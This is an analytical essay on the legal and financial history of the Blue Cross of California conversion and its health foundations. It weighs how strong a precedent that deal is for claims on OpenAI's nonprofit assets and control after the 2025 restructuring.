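- The California HealthCare Foundation is a 501(c)(4) organization, and former Blue Cross directors held most of the seats on its first board. Its charter barred it from politics and lobbying and held it to the stricter conflict-of-interest rules of a 501(c)(3) charity. Changing those terms required the attorney general's approval.

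Three search firms managed the selection of the independent directors under the corporations commissioner's oversight. Community Catalyst's *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets of Blue Cross and Blue Shield* (2004), a state-by-state review from a health advocacy group, calls the Endowment's board search "extremely thorough." The commissioner's department also hired independent consultants to advise on the foundations' mission and governance.

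The HealthCare Foundation's independence was more open to question because its board was made up mostly of the insurer's former directors. PNHP, an organization of doctors who want public health insurance for everyone, complained that Blue Cross and WellPoint board members remained very influential. It said the foundation had funded research on making managed care work, while proposals to study universal public coverage had failed to win funding. But PNHP had its own cause to promote, and a foundation can turn down a proposal for many reasons.

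### How the foundations got the money

The deal closed on May 20, 1996. WellPoint first paid every shareholder $10 a share. Blue Cross received $800 million on its 80 million shares and gave the money to the Endowment, according to the Maryland Insurance Administration (2003), which studied WellPoint's history when the company tried to buy a Maryland insurer. Blue Cross then became a for-profit corporation and merged with WellPoint. The HealthCare Foundation received 53.36 million shares in the merged company (two for every three old ones), plus $235 million for the Blue Cross name and the business the nonprofit had kept.

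Therefore, only about a third of the $3 billion was cash. The Endowment was supposed to end up with more than $2 billion, so it depended on getting a large part of the proceeds from the HealthCare Foundation's shares.

The foundations had five years to cut their voting stake in WellPoint to below 5%. The HealthCare Foundation quickly reduced its share of the company from about 80% to about 43% by June 1997, according to Law Insider's *Amended and Restated Voting Trust Agreement* (1997). The agreement also capped the votes the foundation could cast itself at 50% until May 1999 and 20% until May 2001, and after that at the limit for any other large shareholder.

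The foundation had to place any shares above that limit with a trustee, Wilmington Trust Company. The trustee had to support the company's own nominees for director and, on most other questions, vote as the other shareholders did. The foundation still received the dividends and could order the trustee to sell the shares. The national association had insisted on these limits to keep WellPoint independent of its largest shareholder. As a result, the foundations could not run the company even though they owned most of it at first.

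The two foundations were exposed to WellPoint's share price for up to five years, which turned out well for them. Governing reported that a few years after the conversion, the price had tripled, the two endowments together exceeded $4 billion, and the foundations had made more than $600 million in grants. A fall in the price would have hurt them just as directly. Their terms also required them to give away at least $150 million in 1996 and at least 5% of their combined assets each year after that.

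### Nevada's $1.5 million

Nevada is the usual example of what happens when a state doesn't act. Its Blue Cross plan merged into Colorado's in 1996, two weeks before the Colorado plan applied to become for-profit. Nevada's regulators, including an insurance commissioner who had once worked for Blue Cross, let the plan's assets leave the state without valuing them. Nevada received $1.5 million for a children's health foundation.

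Consumer Reports' *Blue Cross and Blue Shield* reports that Anthem, an insurer based in Indiana, paid $155 million for the Colorado and Nevada plans together in 1999. All of it went to a Colorado foundation. Governing calls Nevada's $1.5 million a tiny fraction of the plan's charitable value, but that is hard to establish now. The Nevada plan owed the Colorado plan $9.8 million, a debt the Colorado plan forgave in the merger, so the Nevada plan may not have been worth much. Nevada's regulators never had it valued, so they had no figure to bargain with.

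Missouri's case is closer to California's. Its regulators let the St. Louis Blue Cross plan put about 80% of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, then changed their minds and tried to recover the charitable assets. The insurer sued the insurance commissioner and the attorney general and lost. A new health foundation then received company stock in a settlement, and that stock was later worth about $400 million.

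### What did conversion do to health insurance?

The foundations' endowments show what charity received, but not whether policyholders ended up better or worse off. Hall and Conover (2003), in *The Impact of Blue Cross Conversions on Accessibility, Affordability, and the Public*, surveyed the health policy effects of the conversions that had begun in California in 1993. They concluded that conversion increases the pressure to make a profit, which can change an insurer's operations for better or worse. Their review covered many plans, so it can't isolate the effects of conversion in California. Beaulieu, a Harvard Business School economist who studied the proposed sale of Maryland's plan to WellPoint, was more pessimistic, finding that quality of care appeared to be lower in the kinds of plans that usually bought converting ones.

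The California Medical Association, which had opposed WellPoint in the conversion dispute, reported that WellPoint's HMO spent 73% of its revenue on care in 1995, while Kaiser, a large nonprofit, spent 96.8%. WellPoint replied that the comparison did not adjust for differences in accounting or the cost of its independent sales agents. The figures cover two very different organizations in a single year, so they are weak evidence of how Blue Cross would have behaved had it stayed nonprofit.

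### The laws that followed

California passed a law in 1995, modeled on the Blue Cross deal, to preserve the charitable assets of HMOs that become for-profit companies. Isenberg then wrote AB 3101, a bill on hospitals and other health facilities, which became law in September 1996, four months after the Blue Cross deal closed.

Under AB 3101, a nonprofit that runs a health facility must notify the attorney general and get written consent before it agrees to sell or transfer the facility. This requirement shifts the burden to the seller. The attorney general can consent, refuse, or consent with conditions. Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 5917* lists the main considerations, which include whether the terms are fair to the nonprofit, whether any private person would gain, and whether the price is fair market value. The law covers only health facilities, and it played no part in the Blue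 Cross case, where the corporations commissioner had the decisive power.

California went on to gain more than 20 health conversion foundations with over $7 billion, more than half of the national total, according to the USC Center on Philanthropy and Public Policy's *Health Philanthropy*. The California Endowment now has more than $3 billion in assets.

In 2025 the heads of the California Endowment and the California Wellness Foundation signed the coalition's petition. Robert Ross, a former chief executive of the Endowment, joined OpenAI's advisory commission.

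## How strong a precedent is Blue Cross for OpenAI?

Blue Cross settled with its regulator after years of bargaining, and no court ever ruled on what the insurer owed the public. The case therefore isn't a binding precedent (a ruling that lower courts must follow). Aguilar and the coalition can use it to show what a determined official can obtain, but Bonta could not argue in court that OpenAI had broken a rule set by the Blue Cross case.

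OpenAI denies that the comparison is useful. In a footnote to OpenAI's reply to the petition, its lawyers wrote that the nonprofit was not converting and that the actions of the 1990s relied on health laws that do not apply to OpenAI.

### Blue Cross also said it was not converting

Blue Cross kept its nonprofit parent, moved its most profitable plans into a subsidiary, WellPoint, and called this a restructuring. According to *WellPoint Health Networks Inc*, it also told Gary Mendoza, the corporations commissioner, that no statute allowed him to make it hand over shares or give up control of WellPoint. OpenAI's lawyers made much the same argument thirty years later.

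Mendoza pressed Blue Cross anyway, demanding cash and 40% of its WellPoint shares in spring 1994, when it still planned to remain a nonprofit. Blue Cross offered cash and 15% of the shares. It agreed to give up everything only that September, after deciding to become a for-profit company itself.

OpenAI's nonprofit has made no such decision, so the bargaining of spring 1994 is a closer match than the $3 billion deal of 1996. When the 2025 restructuring closed, 40% of the OpenAI nonprofit's shares would have been worth $52 billion, and 15% about $20 billion. Both percentages were bargaining positions, so they are weak evidence of what OpenAI might owe. But the 1994 bargaining supports Aguilar on the main point, because a regulator demanded a large transfer of shares, and the company offered one, when full conversion was not under discussion.

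The word "conversion" also matters less than OpenAI's lawyers suggest. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Case Shows Complexity of Navigating Nonprofit Conversions* (2024) explains that a charity can never become something other than a charity. It can only sell its assets, and it must get fair market value through arm's-length bargaining, as if the parties were strangers. A regulator would therefore want to know what left OpenAI's nonprofit in 2019 and 2025, what the nonprofit got in return, and who bargained on its behalf.

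### Which laws applied in the 1990s?

OpenAI's lawyers cite section 5914 of the California Corporations Code, which requires the attorney general's consent to sales of nonprofit health facilities. The section comes from AB 3101, which became law four months after the Blue Cross deal closed and about four years after Health Net's, so neither deal can have relied on it.

The lawyers' broader point is sounder than their citation. Mendoza's power over Blue Cross and the insurer's duty to pay both came from health insurance laws, which do not cover AI companies. Section 5914 doesn't cover them either, because it applies only to nonprofits that run health facilities. Delaware incorporation alone would not exempt OpenAI, since the section extends to nonprofits from other states.

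The coalition's *Petition for Attorney General Action* also blurs the history. It credits "the Attorney General" with securing the foundations of the 1990s, but the decisive official at Blue Cross was Mendoza.

### Can the attorney general's general powers fill the gap?

They can in part. Besides his statutory power to investigate charities, California's attorney general still has older powers to enforce charitable trusts. Attorneys general used those powers long before 1996, in cases unrelated to hospitals. In *Lynch v. Spilman*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1967, the attorney general sued to impose a charitable trust on land that a nonprofit had given to its members when it dissolved.

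Courts have also ordered the remedy the coalition wants. In the Pioneer Society case of 1953, the California Supreme Court upheld an order that gave control of all of one charity's property to another, the Historical Society of Southern California. The California Court of Appeal's *Brown v. Memorial Nat. Home Foundation* concerns a judgment, in a suit by the attorney general, that removed a foundation as trustee of a charitable trust. These rulings are better legal authority for Aguilar than Blue Cross is, because they came from courts and did not depend on a health law.

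They also set a high bar. The Pioneer Society lost its property because it had repudiated its trust. OpenAI's nonprofit still professes its mission, still controls the business and has begun to make large grants. Bonta could simply have withheld consent under section 5914, but now he would have to prove that the nonprofit had broken its duty badly enough for a court to replace it, or at least that it had accepted too low a price.

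### Other differences

| | Blue Cross of California | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Main official | Corporations commissioner, who licensed the insurer | Attorneys general of two states, who would have to sue |
| State of incorporation | California | Delaware |
| Nonprofit's stake in the business | About 80% | 26% in October 2025, roughly 22% after new investment |
| Price of the shares | Public from January 1993 | Private, with an offering expected in 2027 |
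| Charity's control after the deal | Restricted at once, then phased out | Continues through the Class N stock |

Bonta's bargaining position in 2025 was stronger than the table suggests. According to a news report cited in the petition, investors who put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in October 2024 could convert their investment into debt if the company did not restructure within two years. OpenAI's lawyers confirmed that recent investments depended on a change of structure. A lawsuit by either attorney general could have delayed that change, so OpenAI had good reason to bargain.

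The two officials used this leverage mainly to protect safety and the nonprofit's control. Jennings reviewed the deal to make sure that profit would not dilute the safety mission and that the nonprofit would keep control and be treated fairly, according to Cozen O'Connor's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*. Bonta gave up much of his leverage when he agreed not to object. Blue Cross offers Aguilar some encouragement, because Mendoza reopened the matter after his department had approved the insurer's plan and investors had bought WellPoint shares. But Mendoza could still threaten the insurer's license, and Bonta has no such power over OpenAI.

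OpenAI's incorporation in Delaware probably complicates the coalition's case without blocking it. Courts usually apply the law of the state of incorporation to a company's internal affairs, such as its bylaws and board meetings. The coalition cites *Lidow v. Superior Court*, a 2012 California case, for an exception where another state has a more significant relationship to the dispute. It argues that California does, because the nonprofit built up its assets there. OpenAI's lawyers declined to argue the point, and the company later agreed that its nonprofit holds charitable assets in California. Delaware law would also constrain the directors, since the state's highest court held in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) that those who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose and protect the charity's assets. The practical difficulty is that Delaware's attorney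 general might want a different outcome from California's.

The difference in ownership limits how much the coalition can ask for. Blue Cross had sold only about a fifth of WellPoint when Mendoza took up the case. OpenAI's nonprofit raised $130.5 million from donors, while the business has since raised many billions from investors. The Blue Cross deal followed the principle that charity should get the full value of what the nonprofit owned. That principle doesn't give the public a claim to 80% of OpenAI or to the shares that investors paid for.

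WellPoint's public share price made the bargaining easier but did not establish what the company was worth. At the 1994 price of about $27 a share, it was worth about $2.7 billion, but Blue Shield offered $4.8 billion the following March. The share price may have risen in between, but buyers also often pay more for a whole company than its share price implies. A stock market listing would likewise put a price on OpenAI's ordinary shares without showing the value of control or of the nonprofit's old claim on profits above the caps.

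### Is control worth more than money?

The difference in purpose weakens the precedent most. Blue Cross existed to provide Californians with affordable health coverage, and a foundation can pay other organizations to do that kind of work. The OpenAI nonprofit's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, which depends partly on how a handful of companies, including the one the nonprofit controls, build and release the technology.

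More than thirty people, including legal scholars, Nobel laureates and former OpenAI employees, signed *Not for Private Gain*, which argued in April 2025 that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control. They imagined a nonprofit devoted to safe nuclear technology that controlled the Manhattan Project in 1943 and sold that control to pay for other good works. They also cited a 2002 case in which Pennsylvania's attorney general sued to stop a charitable trust from selling the Hershey chocolate company, which it controlled. The court found that even a premium for control would be inadequate. That ruling doesn't bind courts in California or Delaware, but it shows that a court can refuse to accept money as adequate compensation for control.

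Without control of OpenAI, a foundation cannot halt the release of a model. It also cannot carry out the promise in OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first and to help it instead. The attorneys general made OpenAI Group adopt the Charter, but according to Not For Private Gain, this promise isn't legally binding because it isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation.

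Rose Chan Loui, who runs a UCLA center on nonprofit law, broadly agreed about the value of control in a 2024 podcast interview with Rob Wiblin, *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*. Wiblin argued that foundations trying to influence AI have struggled to give away more than a few billion dollars, and that even hundreds of billions in grants might not buy as much influence as control provides. (Paying out 5% of a $190 billion endowment would mean finding good uses for $9.5 billion a year.) Chan Loui replied that the nonprofit would be giving up something that "really can't be paid for". But she doubted that it could still direct the business after taking so much outside investment. If it could not, the best course might be to become independent and get as much as possible, partly in cash so that it could make grants while they still mattered.

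In its answer to *Not for Private Gain*, the coalition starts from the same doubt. It calls the nonprofit's board "captive" and says the board had control only in name. When OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in charge, Fred Blackwell of the San Francisco Foundation said this did not address the nonprofit's independence from profit-seeking. He called for the assets to go to an independent public trust. Aguilar himself asked in The Chronicle of Philanthropy whether the nonprofit was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk".

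*Not for Private Gain* anticipated part of this argument. Its signatories listed occasions when OpenAI had reportedly rushed safety tests or broken promises, and conceded that a reader might take the list as proof that nonprofit control doesn't work. They responded that the attorneys general should enforce the nonprofit's duty rather than let OpenAI remove it. That is a good reason not to sell control, but it isn't a reason to leave control with the present directors.

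The two camps have since moved closer. Michael Dorff, a corporate law scholar at UCLA, and Tyler Whitmer, who helped organize the open letter, warned in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose* (June 2025) that directors chosen by a nonprofit can still put profit first. The October deal partly met their concern by requiring OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission in decisions about safety. In November, Not For Private Gain judged the deal much better than the original plan but said it gave the nonprofit less control than it used to have. It added that the power to choose directors would be "effectively meaningless" if people who sat on both boards were loyal mainly to the company.

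Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, a UCLA law professor, had argued in *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* that the law allows a charity to abandon its purpose only in extraordinary circumstances, and they saw none in OpenAI's case. They said the nonprofit must receive fair market value, become independent of OpenAI and keep its original purpose, conditions that cover both camps' concerns. Control matters legally as well as practically. In an article that the coalition quotes, they and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, described the 2019 arrangement as "painstakingly structured" to protect the nonprofit's charitable status, which it did by putting the nonprofit's board in charge.

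Control is probably worth more to this mission than an endowment, provided that the people who hold it are willing to use it. The safety committee's two requests for delays suggest that this control has some force, though the failed dismissal of Altman in 2023 suggests that it has limits. This mixed record is a reason to make the nonprofit's board more independent rather than to give up control.

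### Who should hold the shares?

Copying the Blue Cross deal exactly would therefore be a mistake. Its limits on the foundations' shares and votes kept WellPoint independent of them. Similar limits at OpenAI would remove the nonprofit influence that *Not for Private Gain* argued for protecting.

Aguilar and Bracy's revised demand avoids most of this problem because it would move only the assets unrelated to governance to a new charity. Not For Private Gain did not propose such a split, but one of its arguments supports it. The group worries that the nonprofit's warrant, which pays out only if OpenAI Group's share price rises more than tenfold, gives the nonprofit a reason to favor speed over caution when deciding whether a model is safe to release. If a separate charity held the warrant and the ordinary shares, the people making safety decisions would have a smaller financial stake in those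 decisions.

Selling the shares would, however, make it easier to remove the directors the nonprofit chooses. Shareholders can remove an OpenAI Group director by a two-thirds vote. If that means two-thirds of all ordinary shares, and a charity with 26% votes against removal, about 90% of the remaining shares must vote in favor. That figure falls to about 85% if the charity holds 22%, and to two-thirds once it has sold everything. A new charity could keep a block of shares to make removal harder and sell the rest gradually. The sales would also make it less dependent on a single company. The coalition said in January 2026 that it would press the existing nonprofit to reduce the same dependence.

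There are alternatives to a separate charity. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark controls a drug company and makes large grants from the same wealth. Critics of OpenAI told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the Danish foundation differs from OpenAI's nonprofit because its board is fully independent. If board independence is the difference that matters, replacing most of the OpenAI nonprofit's directors might achieve much of what Aguilar wants without moving any assets.

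Even the Blue Cross deal fell short of the independence the coalition now demands, because the insurer's former directors at first dominated the board of the foundation that received the shares.

### What could an independent foundation fund?

A new charity would have less freedom than the health foundations did. The main authority is again the California Court of Appeal's *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977). According to Quimbee's case summary, Queen of Angels was a charity formed in 1927 mainly to run a hospital, though its articles also allowed other medical work. It ran into financial trouble, leased the hospital to an outside company, and planned to spend the rent on outpatient clinics. The attorney general argued that this would abandon the charity's primary purpose, and the court agreed despite its broader articles.

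The OpenAI nonprofit's 2020 certificate has a similar structure. The nonprofit's main purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, "including by conducting and/or funding artificial intelligence research". The nonprofit "may also" support the safe development and distribution of the technology and its benefits, study its effects on society, and support related work in education, economics and safety policy.

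An independent foundation could therefore pay for research on making AI safe, outside testing of powerful models, or studies of how AI affects jobs. It could probably support some training for workers whose jobs AI has changed. If it spent everything on job training, it would be in much the same position as Queen of Angels was with its clinics. Spending on housing or general medical care in California would be very hard to justify, however great the need. Many coalition members work on housing, wages and poverty, so the foundation could fund them only for projects with a real connection to AI.

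The existing nonprofit faces the same limits. *Not for Private Gain* objected to OpenAI's original plan partly because general charity in health care, education and science would not advance the nonprofit's specific purpose. The nonprofit has since promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for AI resilience. Using AI to find treatments plausibly spreads the technology's benefits, but ordinary medical grants could be challenged.

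The 2015 certificate better supports a foundation that only makes grants, because it described the nonprofit's specific purpose as *funding* work on AI and did not mention controlling a company. The coalition argues that assets the nonprofit acquired before the 2020 amendment must still serve the earlier purpose. If a court agreed, it would be harder to argue that money can never replace control, at least for those assets. But the earlier purpose also included open-sourcing the technology when applicable, which a new charity might consider unsafe for the most powerful models.

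Queen of Angels brought its own case asking a judge to rule on its plans. A new charity could do the same before it spent the money, so Bonta would not have to guess how a court would resolve this.
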